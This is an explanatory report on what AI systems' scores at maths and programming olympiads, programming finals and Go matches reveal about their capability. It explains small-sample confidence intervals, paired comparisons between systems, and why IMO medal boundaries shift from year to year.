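# What a single high-profile contest can show about AI capability

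## What are these contests, and how have AI systems scored?

Developers have tested AI systems in public against strong human opponents for decades. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played six games against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol in 2016. Since 2024 the contests have usually been student olympiads or programming finals, where AI systems attempt the same new problems as the human contestants, often under the same time limit. The problems are demanding, but there are few of them. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six, and the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) had twelve, so any conclusion about a system's skill rests on a small number of results.

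In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced, two days apart, that their systems had solved the same five of the six problems at that year's IMO. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Informed readers disagreed about whether this showed anything new. Alexander Wei of OpenAI wrote in his announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, that the result "underscores how fast AI has advanced in recent years". In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the important thing was that two companies now had language models performing at gold-medal level. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis found the scores impressive but their wider meaning unknown. They mocked an OpenAI researcher's comparison with the moon landing, pointing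 out that the two systems had joined a 45-way tie for 27th place in a contest for school students.

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, attributes how little the contest revealed to bad luck with the problems. On a difficulty scale maintained by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, the five solved problems rated between 5 and 25, and AI systems could already solve problems of that kind. The sixth rated 50, far above anything any system had solved. The contest had almost no problems in between, where a new capability would have been visible.

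### Formats and scoring

Each country can send up to six pre-university students to the IMO. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. They may use only writing and drawing instruments. Solutions are written proofs, and graders score each one from 0 to 7 in whole points. The problems must be new and stay secret until the contest, which matters for AI because a model's training data may include any older problem and its solution. The jury decides the medals afterwards, based on that year's scores.

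The headline AI scores of 28, 35 and 42 correspond to four, five and six complete proofs. These results include little partial credit, so for these systems the seven-point scale has worked much like pass or fail.

At the ICPC World Finals, teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. A program earns credit only if it passes all the judges' hidden tests, but teams can try again after a rejection. The ICPC rules rank teams by the number of problems solved and break ties by total time, adding 20 minutes for each rejected attempt at a problem the team eventually solves. Rejected attempts can therefore affect a team's rank only among teams that solved the same number of problems. OpenAI's system solved the hardest problem of the 2025 finals on its ninth submission and received full credit for it.

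The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the IMO. School students compete individually in two five-hour sessions, with three problems in each. Under IOI 2025's *Contest Rules*, each problem carries up to 100 points and is split into subtasks worth part of that total, so a slow or incomplete program can still earn points. Contestants may submit up to 50 times per problem and learn their subtask scores as they go. An AI system can make heavy use of that allowance. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's system wrote 200 candidate programs per problem in a round, submitted ten of them, and used the scores in the next round. Software around a model that makes repeated attempts, checks them and selects among them is called a scaffold.

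AtCoder, a Japanese contest platform, invites leading competitive programmers to its World Tour Finals, which have two divisions. In the Algorithm division, contestants solve problems with definite right answers, and in 2026 there were five. In the Heuristics division, they spend hours improving a program for an optimisation task that has no practical perfect solution, so they are ranked against each other rather than marked right or wrong. The two AI results from AtCoder come from different divisions, so they are not measured on the same scale.

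In a Go match, two players play an agreed number of games. The player with the white stones receives compensation that includes half a point, so each game ends in a win for one side. There is no problem set, so the difficulty of the test depends on the strength of the opponent.

### Results from 2015 to 2026

Most published scores come from the entrants. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) gives Google DeepMind's results for two years of the IMO, and *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) gives the company's ICPC results. The Decoder, a news site, covers OpenAI's programming results in three reports: *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level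 score* and *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

AI systems achieved their first perfect IMO scores in 2026. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored 42 out of 42. Huawei also announced full marks, according to an agency story published by GMA News, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. NVIDIA's official entry scored one point above the gold boundary, with full credit on four problems and one point on each of the other two (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026).

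| Date | Contest | AI system | Result | Human comparison | Source of AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2015 | Go, five formal games | AlphaGo | Won 5–0 | Fan Hui, European champion | Published game records |
| Mar 2016 | Go, five games | AlphaGo | Won 4–1 | Lee Sedol, 18 international titles | Published game records |
| May 2017 | Go, three games | AlphaGo | Won 3–0 | Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world | Published game records |
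| Jul 2024 | IMO | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28/42 | Gold boundary 29 | Luong and Lockhart |
| Sep 2024 | IOI | OpenAI system | 49th percentile | Just short of bronze | The Decoder |
| Jul 2025 | AtCoder, Heuristics | OpenAI system | 2nd place | One human finalist ahead | The Decoder |
| Jul 2025 | IMO | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35/42 | Gold boundary 35; five contestants on 42 | Luong and Lockhart |
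| Jul 2025 | IMO | OpenAI experimental model | 35/42 | As above | *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* |
| Summer 2025 | IOI | OpenAI system | 6th place | Five of 330 contestants ahead | The Decoder |
| Sep 2025 | ICPC World Finals | OpenAI system | 12/12 | Best team 11/12 | The Decoder |
| Sep 2025 | ICPC World Finals | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10/12 | Best team 11/12 | Lin and Cheng |
| Mid-2026 | AtCoder, Algorithm | OpenAI system | 8,300 points, 5/5 solved | Runner-up 4,300 | The Decoder |
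| Jul 2026 | IMO | dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | 42/42 | Seven of 666 contestants on 42 | Chen |
| Jul 2026 | IMO | Celia (Huawei) | Full marks | As above | GMA News |
| Jul 2026 | IMO | Nemotron system (NVIDIA) | 30/42 | Gold boundary 29 | *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* |
| Aug 2026 | IOI | Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC (NVIDIA) | 535.4/600 | Best contestant 498.27 | Ficek and colleagues |

The rows differ in how official they are. NVIDIA's IOI run, for instance, took place during the contest and under its time and submission limits, but the organisers did not supervise or rank it. Other reports came after the contests. *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, an October 2026 paper, lists results of 600 out of 600 on the IOI problems and six out of six on machine-readable versions of the IMO problems.

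The table has no row for the 2026 ICPC World Finals because they haven't been held yet. The rules still list the Dubai event for 15–20 November 2026, but the ICPC home page now gives 4–9 April 2027.

Despite the gaps and mixed conditions, AI systems' results have clearly improved. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on AI and mathematical discovery, recalls a joke from lectures in July 2025 that AI was about as good as the twelve-year-old Terence Tao, who won IMO medals before his teens. By November 2026 the joke was out of date. The paper also repeats an older joke from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who reasoned in 2020 that since computers had passed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, they should pass them at proving theorems by 2030. Listeners laughed because the forecast was based on two data points. It now looks conservative, but even if it proves right, two data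 points were weak evidence for it.

### Item, ability, difficulty and two measures of evidence

An **item** is one scored unit of a contest, such as a problem at an olympiad or a game in a match. **Ability** is a system's underlying level of skill, which can only be estimated from results. For AI, the system is the model together with its scaffold, the software it runs in. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes later runs on the 2026 IMO problems in which the same model, GLM 5.2, averaged 20.7 points in its maker's software and 32.0 in AutoFyn's, which moved it across a medal boundary.

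**Difficulty** is how hard an item is for a particular group of people or AI systems. The first problem of the 2025 IMO was the easiest of the six for people, who can see that removing one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. No publicly available model solved the problem in tests by MathArena, a project that runs models on new contests, and according to Epoch AI, the two gold-medal systems needed paragraphs of algebra for that step. At the 2025 ICPC finals, no university team solved Problem C, about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts, but Gemini solved it within half an hour.

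A **confidence interval** is the range of values for an unknown quantity that fits the data at a stated level of confidence. If a system solves five problems out of six, and we assume for simplicity that it has the same chance of solving every problem of that type, the standard exact calculation gives a 95% interval for that chance of about 36% to more than 99%. A system at the low end, which fails nearly two problems in three, would still have a 2.5% chance of solving at least five of the six.

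A **likelihood ratio** is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. To apply this to the dispute of July 2025 with invented figures, suppose the new systems solved easy-to-medium problems 95% of the time, each independently of the others, and the best systems from a few months earlier solved them 90% of the time. Solving five out of five would be only 1.3 times as probable at the new level as at the old one (0.95⁵ against 0.90⁵), so that result would barely help distinguish the two levels. If the earlier systems had solved such problems only 40% of the time, the ratio would be about 76.

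Each side in 2025 had something like one of these comparisons in mind. Marcus and Davis compared the new systems with models already released, the best of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 13 points on the same six problems, and concluded that the new systems were much stronger. Epoch AI compared them with the most that existing systems could do. In May an earlier Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could reportedly reach the same five IMO solutions with enough scaffolding, though Marcus and Davis noted that two of them took problem-specific hints. So the dispute was largely about which earlier system to use as the baseline. Epoch AI had the stronger case on the narrower question of whether language models could now do harder mathematics than any earlier AI. Google's AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and the 2025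 exam had no problem near that level on which the new systems could match it.

### Did it, could it again, and what else?

A reader who sees "AI wins gold" may want to know any of three things, and the evidence for them differs.

Contest organisers can largely establish whether a system solved the problems. The IMO confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and correct, and the ICPC did the same for Gemini's programs. OpenAI did not enter the 2025 IMO, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported, but ran its model on the problems itself and engaged its own graders. The organisers who confirmed answers expressly did not vouch for the systems that produced them.

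The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that the organisation could not validate "whether the results can be reproduced". One way to check is to run the system again on the same problems, since a language model's output varies from run to run. Ficek and colleagues provide a rare measurement of this variation. After the 2026 IOI, they ran their standard pipeline five more times, without the adjustments they had made for the contest. The scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. Every run scored well above the gold boundary of 361.12, so the gold-level result was not a fluke. But the lowest score was below the best human's 498.27, so "gold-medal level" is a more secure description of that pipeline than "beat every human contestant".

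The other meaning is a fresh set of problems from the same kind of contest, which repeat runs on the old set cannot replace. Lin and Cheng mention internal studies in which a similar version of Gemini also reached gold level on the ICPC finals of 2023 and 2024. This widens the sample from one contest to three, but the added problems had been public for a year or more. The 2025 IMO did offer a sign of reliability. Epoch AI, despite its doubts, credited the systems with five natural-language proofs without a logical gap, with a single submission allowed for each.

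Announcements have tended to go furthest beyond their evidence when they describe what else a system can do. Lin and Cheng generalized from twelve programming problems to designing drugs and microchips, arguing that these require the same skills: understanding a complex problem, planning a series of steps and carrying them out without error. That may be true, but the contest tested only programming. In a comment that Willison (2025) posted that July, the mathematician Daniel Litt urged caution even about generalizing from olympiad to research mathematics. IMO contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years and requires long-term planning and consistency that a timed exam does not.

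Litt acknowledged that the obstacles might soon be overcome, and AI has since progressed faster than most people expected in 2025. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports a general feeling among mathematicians that the months before November 2026 brought a "phase transition" in what AI systems can do. The July 2025 olympiad scores were equally compatible with this rapid progress and with much slower progress.

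## How much can a score on six or twelve problems tell you?

A perfect score on six problems is compatible with a wide range of abilities. The simplest way to calculate that range is to treat the problems as random draws from a large pool of similar ones and ask what share of the pool the system would solve, which this report calls the solve rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposed the same starting point for language model tests in general, treating the questions as a sample from an unseen "super-population" and the score as useful for estimating how the model would do on all of it. The assumption of random draws is wrong for contests, because setters choose problems to differ in difficulty. The calculation still gives figures that anyone can check, and most of them only need to be reinterpreted without the assumption.

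### Which solve rates fit a given score

An exact confidence interval leaves out every solve rate that would make the actual score too surprising. At 95% confidence, it excludes a rate if that rate gives less than a 2.5% chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, or less than a 2.5% chance of a score at least as low. The statisticians Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934.

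The score in the earlier example was five out of six. A system with solve rate p solves at least five problems with probability 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶. This equals 0.025 when p is 0.359, so the lower limit is 36%. The system solves at most five with probability 1 − p⁶, which equals 0.025 when p is 0.996, so the upper limit is 99.6%.

A system that can solve a share p of the problem pool has a p⁶ chance of scoring six out of six. That chance is 0.025 when p is 0.541, so the interval for a perfect score runs from 54% to 100%. It extends to 100% because a system that could solve the whole pool would always get a perfect score. For twelve out of twelve, solving p¹² = 0.025 gives an interval of 74% to 100%.

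The lower limit rises slowly as perfect scores accumulate. A system would need to solve 36 problems in a row, or six olympiads, to raise it above 90%. Getting above 95% takes 72 problems, and getting above 99% takes 368.

A Bayesian calculation can give the probability that the solve rate lies in a particular range. A confidence interval does not give this probability, although people often read it that way. The Bayesian calculation needs a prior, meaning a statement of how plausible each solve rate was before the contest. The uniform prior makes all rates from 0 to 100% equally plausible. With that prior, the updated distribution after s successes and f failures is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). For six out of six, the probability that the solve rate is below x is x⁷, and cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a range of 59% to 99.6%. The upper end is below 100% only because the method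 trims both ends.

| Score | Normal approximation | Exact interval | Bayesian interval, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 54% to 113% | 36% to 99.6% | 42% to 96% |
| 6/6 | 100% to 100% | 54% to 100% | 59% to 99.6% |
| 10/12 | 62% to 104% | 52% to 98% | 55% to 95% |
| 12/12 | 100% to 100% | 74% to 100% | 75% to 99.8% |

The Bayesian version also gives the probability that the solve rate exceeds 90%, which is 15% after five out of six, 52% after six out of six and 75% after twelve out of twelve. It gives a system that has just scored six out of six a 7 in 13 chance (about 54%) of doing so again on six new problems from the pool.

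These answers depend on the prior. A uniform prior treats a solve rate of 5% as being as plausible as one of 95%, and nobody believed that about a leading system in the summer of 2026. A better-informed reader would start with higher expectations and finish with a narrower interval, but much of the extra precision would come from those expectations rather than from the contest.

### Why the usual error bar fails

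The first column of figures in the table comes from the formula that most people learn first. It takes the score as a fraction, s, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n) for n problems. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, but six results are not many. Because the bell curve is symmetrical and has no end, the interval for five out of six runs past 100%. For a perfect score, s(1 − s) is zero and the interval has no width, as if six successes proved that the system could never fail. With six problems, only a score of three gives an interval that has some width and stays between 0 and 100%.

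A system with a true solve rate of 90% gets a perfect score on six problems 53% of the time. Each time, the formula gives an interval of "100% to 100%", which excludes the true rate. An interval that should contain the true rate 95% of the time therefore contains it less than half the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula by simulation. They drew 100 solve rates at random, simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The formula's normal approximation gave 95% intervals that contained the true rate too rarely at every size, and only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also did badly. On a perfect score it fails for the same reason as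 the formula, since resampling six successes can only give six successes.

The Bayesian and Wilson intervals worked. The Wilson interval is an adjusted version of the normal approximation and gives 44% to 97% for five out of six. Bowyer and colleagues prefer both to the exact interval, which is safe but usually wider than necessary. Their main simulation favours the Bayesian method because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. When they used other distributions, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide for small tests, which is safer than being too narrow.

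The paper was partly a reply to Miller, who had recommended error bars based on the central limit theorem. Both sides agree that developers should report error bars, and Miller's formulas assume a large number of questions. In one of Miller's worked examples, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models needs 969 independent questions. Contests have far fewer problems than Miller's method was designed for. Bowyer and colleagues showed that many specialised AI tests also have too few, including a 15-problem American mathematics exam on which several models' error bars shrank to zero or extended past 100%.

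### Comparing two systems on the same twelve problems

At the 2025 ICPC finals, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems and Gemini solved ten. The separate confidence intervals for their success rates, 74% to 100% and 52% to 98%, overlap heavily, but they don't account for both systems having faced the same problems. A paired comparison does, by matching the systems' results problem by problem, so a hard set cannot make one of them look worse than the other.

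Both systems solved ten of the twelve problems, so those ten don't help to compare them. OpenAI's system also solved the other two, and Gemini solved neither. If the systems were equally good, each of these two problems was equally likely to go to either system. OpenAI's system would then win both with probability 1/4, and one system or the other would win both with probability 1/2, which is the p-value of the exact two-sided test.

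The systems differed on only two problems, so 0.5 was the lowest p-value possible, and it doesn't show that they were equally good. To get below the customary threshold of 0.05, a system has to solve at least six problems that its rival misses and miss none that its rival solves (six gives p = 0.03). If it misses one that its rival solves, it has to solve eight that its rival misses. Against a perfect twelve, the rival would have to score six or less for the difference to be significant. At an olympiad marked pass or fail, the only significant result would be six against zero. Under separate uniform priors, the Bayesian calculation gives an 89% probability that OpenAI's system had the higher solve rate, so a reader could sensibly bet that it did.

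The comparison with humans is even less settled. The best university team solved eleven of the twelve problems, all but Problem C, which no team solved. Gemini solved ten, including Problem C, but missed two that the team solved. They therefore differed on only three problems, and a two-to-one split is no evidence that either is better.

OpenAI's score also includes retries. According to the company's statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced, its first submission was correct on 11 of the 12 problems. Counting only first submissions would reduce the exact lower limit for the solve rate from 74% to 62%.

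Pairing becomes powerful when there are more problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers a 164-question programming test on which a typical model scores 50%. An unpaired comparison with one answer per question can detect differences as small as about 11 percentage points. Pairing reduces that to 8, and also averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

### Problems, runs and graders

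A score could have come out differently if the setters had chosen other problems, if the system had answered the same problems differently on another run, or if other graders had marked the same answers differently.

Whether the choice of problems adds uncertainty depends on what the reader wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a system's accuracy on the questions it was set, from "generalized accuracy", its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the reader wants to know how reliably a system can solve the 2026 olympiad paper, benchmark accuracy is the relevant measure, and the choice of problems adds no uncertainty. But that choice may be the largest source of uncertainty about generalized accuracy, which is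 the relevant measure of how good the system is at olympiad mathematics.

Tests with the same average score can differ in how much answers to the same question vary and how much the questions vary in difficulty. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did better on some questions than others. On logical fallacies, their answers to the same question varied more, and the questions differed less in difficulty.

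Running a system more times on the same problems reduces the error from run-to-run variation, but not the error from the choice of problems. In Miller's analysis, the variance of an average score is (V + R/K)/n, where n is the number of problems, K is the number of runs on each, V is the variance in the chance of success across problems, and R is the average run-to-run variance on a single problem. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across problems, so V is 1/12 and R is 1/6. With those values, a score on six problems has a standard error of 20 percentage points with one run and 14 with four, and no number of runs can bring it below about 12. Four runs on six problems give the same standard error as one run on twelve, and unlimited runs on six give the same as one run on eighteen.

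Repeated runs are still useful. Across many tests, Wang found that run-to-run chance usually added more uncertainty to a comparison of two models than the choice of questions did. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the variation between questions cancels out in a paired comparison.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model wrote four independent solutions to each of the six problems on the 2026 olympiad, without tools or a scaffold. Three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other Claude models, judged every proof, and a proof counted as correct only if all three accepted it. All 24 passed. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance so that nobody could pick the best-looking one. They gave each solution 7 out of 7, for a total of 42.

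The 24 successes are strong evidence about these six problems, with an exact lower limit of 86% for the model's average solve rate on them. They are weaker evidence about the wider pool. Miller warns against treating repeated answers to one problem as independent evidence about other problems. If a problem happens to suit the model, the model will probably solve it four times out of four. In the extreme case where all runs on a problem agree, 24 results carry no more information than six, and the lower limit returns to 54%. One of the 24 solutions came from a further attempt at lower effort, after the model had reached its 256,000-token output limit. Counting that as a failure would reduce the 86% to 79%.

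Testing on similar problems wastes effort in the same way as repeating runs. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared two ways of making a 100-question arithmetic test. With 100 templates, scores varied between versions of the test with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten templates and ten variants of each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points.

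In Qiu's experiments with software tasks, tests that took all 40 tasks from a single code repository gave no information about how much repositories differ, and error bars based on resampling the repositories never contained the right answer. Olympiad problems are far more varied than tasks from one repository, but they do come from one contest in one year. Their results likewise cannot show how much a system's score would vary from one year's exam to the next, which can only be measured with other exams.

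Grading adds little uncertainty in programming contests, where hidden tests decide the result. At the ICPC finals, an official judge evaluated OpenAI's submissions in parallel with the students', according to The Decoder. Proofs are harder to mark, and Anthropic calls the task "challenging and subjective". Its human experts agreed with the three models on all six solutions they checked, which is reassuring, but six is another small sample. By the exact calculation, up to 46% of the proofs the models accept could still be flawed. A rate that high is unlikely, but more runs would not rule it out, because judges that overlook a certain kind of gap will overlook it every time.

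### When the problems are meant to differ

Setters choose problems rather than drawing them at random from a pool, and they usually include some that most contestants can solve and some that very few can. A system's chance of success therefore differs from problem to problem, but this undermines the calculations less than one might expect.

The lower limits still hold when problems differ in difficulty, but they apply to the average chance of solving a problem. The chance of a perfect score is the product of the chances on the individual problems, and for a given average that product is largest when the chances are all equal. A system with an 83% chance on every problem gets a perfect six about one time in three, while a system that always solves five of the problems and never solves the sixth has the same average but never gets a perfect score. Unequal difficulty therefore makes a perfect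 score harder to reach by luck, and 54% remains a safe lower limit for the average over papers with that mix of difficulties. Qiu found the same effect in a set of mathematics problems. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time when every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, but only 58% of the time when the mix varied from test to test.

The paired test compares two systems on one problem at a time, so it doesn't depend on the problems being equally hard. The result for OpenAI and Gemini is still p = 0.5.

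The overall solve rate cannot be assumed to apply to each problem. After a single perfect paper, the system's chance on the hardest problem could be as low as 2.5%, if it was certain to solve the other five. Anthropic's repeated runs were most useful here, because four successes out of four on the hardest problem raise the lower limit for that problem to 40%. They do not show how the system would do on other problems of the same difficulty. Estimating that requires a statistical model that gives each problem its own difficulty and is fitted to results on many problems.

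One success can still be very informative if nobody expected it. Wang points out that people would not object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem, since its chance of success beforehand was close to zero. The sixth problem of the 2025 olympiad could have been a smaller example, because it was rated much harder than any an AI system had solved. If OpenAI's or Google's system had solved it, that solution would have been stronger evidence of new ability than the other five combined, although it would not have shown how reliably the system could repeat it.

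## Why can the same medal mean different things in different years?

Gold at the IMO goes to roughly the top twelfth of each year's contestants, so the score needed varies. The cutoff was 24 points in 2021, equivalent to three complete solutions plus three points of partial credit, and 35 points in 2025, equivalent to five complete solutions. An AI system whose ability never changed could therefore win gold one year and miss it the next, and two systems with the same medal may have solved different numbers of problems.

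### How the jury sets the boundaries

After marking ends, a jury of the national team leaders chooses the medal boundaries. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) sets out the rule. No more than half the contestants may receive medals unless two-thirds of the jury agree to exceed that limit, and golds, silvers and bronzes must be in a ratio of about 1:2:3. If exactly half the contestants win medals, about one contestant in twelve wins gold. Since 2015 the jury has voted on bar charts of how many medals each proposal would give, without seeing the scores behind them, which makes it harder for leaders to vote for whatever suits their own students.

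Everyone on the same score gets the same medal, so the jury can rarely hit those proportions exactly and has to choose among a few possible cuts. Myers looked for a formula that would reproduce the jury's past choices, but none matched them all. A firm limit of half, for example, would have set a different bronze boundary from the jury's in 17 of the 41 contests from 1986 to 2026, including the last four. For 2024, three of Myers's seven formulas for the higher medals would have set a higher gold boundary, giving 46 golds instead of the jury's 58.

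The boundaries below come from the IMO's *Results* table and, for the latest year, from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

| Year | Gold from | Silver from | Share of contestants with gold | Medal for four complete solutions (28 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 31 | 24 | 8.0% | Silver |
| 2021 | 24 | 19 | 8.4% | Gold |
| 2022 | 34 | 29 | 7.5% | Bronze |
| 2023 | 32 | 25 | 8.7% | Silver |
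| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 9.5% | Silver |
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 11.4% | Silver |
| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 8.3% | Silver |

Over these seven years, four complete solutions (28 points) won gold only in 2021, and in 2022 they fell a point short of silver. Five complete solutions (35 points) won gold every year, though in 2025 they only just met the cutoff. A score of 28 would have won gold in 7 of the 27 contests since 2000, and 35 would have won it in every contest since 1996. Some earlier contests required more than 35 for gold, including 40 in 1994 and a perfect 42 in 1987.

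For AI systems, which earn little partial credit, a single point can decide the medal. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system scored 28 with four complete solutions, one point short of gold. NVIDIA's system also had four complete solutions in 2026, but two points from other problems raised its score to 30, which earned gold. One British student won gold that year with four complete solutions and one extra point.

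NVIDIA's score of 30 would have earned a silver medal in 2025. According to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* pages, a contestant with 30 points that year ranked 100th and did at least as well as 84% of the field. According to the IMO results for the team in 57th place, a contestant in 2026 needed only 25 points to do as well relative to the field.

The gold threshold at the programming olympiad also changes from year to year. It was 438.30 out of 600 in 2025, according to the International Olympiad in Informatics, and 361.12 in 2026, according to Ficek and colleagues. A program that scored 400 in both years would have earned silver in 2025 and gold in 2026. The informatics jury can match the target medal proportions more closely, because scores run to hundredths of a point and ties are less of a problem. In 2025 it gave medals to 165 of 330 contestants, exactly half, and 28 of the medals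 were gold.

### Forty-six contestants on 35 points

At the 2025 IMO, ties left the jury with two poor options for the gold boundary. The official ranking puts contestants with 35 points in 27th place, so 26 people scored higher. Since 72 people won gold, 46 had exactly 35. (Counts from the week of the contest gave 45.) The jury could award 26 golds, to 4% of contestants, or 72, to 11%. The 1:2:3 ratio of gold, silver and bronze medals called for 53 or 54 golds. The jury chose 72, which was nearer, and all of Myers's formulas agree with that choice.

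As a result, a larger share of contestants won gold than in any year since 1981, even though no year since 1995 had a higher gold boundary. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced its gold-level score, it wrote that about 8% of contestants receive gold, which is right for a typical year but too low for that year.

Most of the 46 students, like the two AI systems, solved the first five problems but not the sixth. Three of the six British contestants, for example, got full marks on the first five and no marks on the sixth, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025). Many students finished on the same score because the paper had five fairly accessible problems and one that almost nobody could do.

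### What the 2025 paper could measure

Greg Burnham made the fullest case that this spread of difficulty spoiled the contest as a test of AI, in the Epoch AI analysis of August 2025. His argument relies on ratings from *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, by the US coach Evan Chen (2025). The scale goes up in steps of 5, and in practice few problems rate above 50. A problem rated 5 is "very easy" by IMO standards. A problem rated 25 is "medium", and members of the strongest teams may begin to have trouble with it. A problem rated 40 is "hard", and no country should get full marks on it from its whole team. A problem rated 50 is "brutal", and Chen expects at most about five students to solve it.

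The six problems in the 2025 paper had difficulty ratings of 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. A normal paper has two easy problems, two medium and two hard, as in 2024, when the ratings were 5, 25, 45, 10, 35 and 40. The 2025 paper was unusual in having both five problems at 25 or below and one at 50. Since 2000, only the 2001 paper also had five or more problems at 25 or below, and only the 2007 and 2020 papers also had a problem at 50.

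Burnham concluded that the result placed AI ability somewhere between "medium" and "brutal". A system would have scored 35 points whether it could solve problems only up to a difficulty of 25 or all the way up to 45. Failing the last problem ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

Burnham thought reaching "medium" was mostly not new, citing the harder problem Deep Think had solved in May and the performance of public models on the same exam. When MathArena gave Gemini 2.5 Pro four attempts at each problem, the model solved the problem rated 25 and got substantial partial credit on both problems rated 15. Each attempt was the winner of a knockout tournament among 32 drafts, judged by the model itself, and Burnham took this as a sign that extra computation alone would get a model much of the way to gold.

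Reading the proofs did not change Burnham's mind. Problem 3 asked contestants to bound a family of functions that satisfy a divisibility condition. The obvious first step is to substitute prime numbers, which makes the problem much easier to solve. The AI proofs took the same route as Chen's. Problem 2 required long, laborious geometry, which the systems completed. Problem 6 asked for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving one square bare in every row and column. The answer is far lower than the natural guess of 4,048, and no language model found it, let alone proved it. Burnham would have preferred a somewhat easier problem of the same character. Before the contest, in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, Burnham had distinguished results that would generate hype from results that would show something new.

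### How well the argument holds up

The ratings are one person's opinion, as Chen acknowledges. In the blog post *MOHS was a mistake*, Chen, writing as vEnhance (2024), complained that the scale had started endless arguments and that students who confidently predict how many people solved a problem are often far off. The ratings do match the results to some extent. When the six ratings for each year are added up, the hardest papers since 2000 are those of 2017 and 2021, which also had the two lowest gold boundaries, 25 and 24. But the paper with the lowest total is from 2001, when contestants averaged only 31% of the marks, compared with 44% in 2025. Chen rates problems for well-trained students, and the 2001 contestants may have been less well trained.

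Evidence besides the ratings supports Burnham's description of 2025. Willison noted that only 6 of the 630 contestants got full marks on Problem 6 and 55 more got partial marks. Chen also helped grade Problem 3 and wrote about it as vEnhance (2025) in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. Chen normally feels lucky to solve a problem from that slot within four and a half hours, but on the morning of the attempt woke at five and had a full solution by six. Chen then concluded that the jury had misjudged the problem and that the medal boundaries would be high.

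Burnham's main concession was about the reliability of the two systems, which had each produced five sound proofs with one submission per problem. No program can check a proof written in ordinary prose, so the systems had to check for themselves whether their arguments were complete. Burnham thought such reliability could matter well outside mathematics, in any field where experts recognise good work but cannot automate the check. The evidence is still thin, because both systems succeeded on the same five rather easy problems, and by the exact method used earlier for perfect scores, five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%.

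Others thought the result was news because of the kind of system that achieved it. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, wrote that the model worked from the official problem statements without tools or internet access. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning (training by reward) and extra computation while answering, rather than "narrow, task-specific methodology". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly described the result as "an LLM doing math and not a specific formal math system", in a statement that a commenter reproduced on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. DeepMind's 2024 entry had been built specifically for formal mathematics. A general model that reaches nearly the same level is news even if it solves nothing harder, because its methods might carry over to other subjects.

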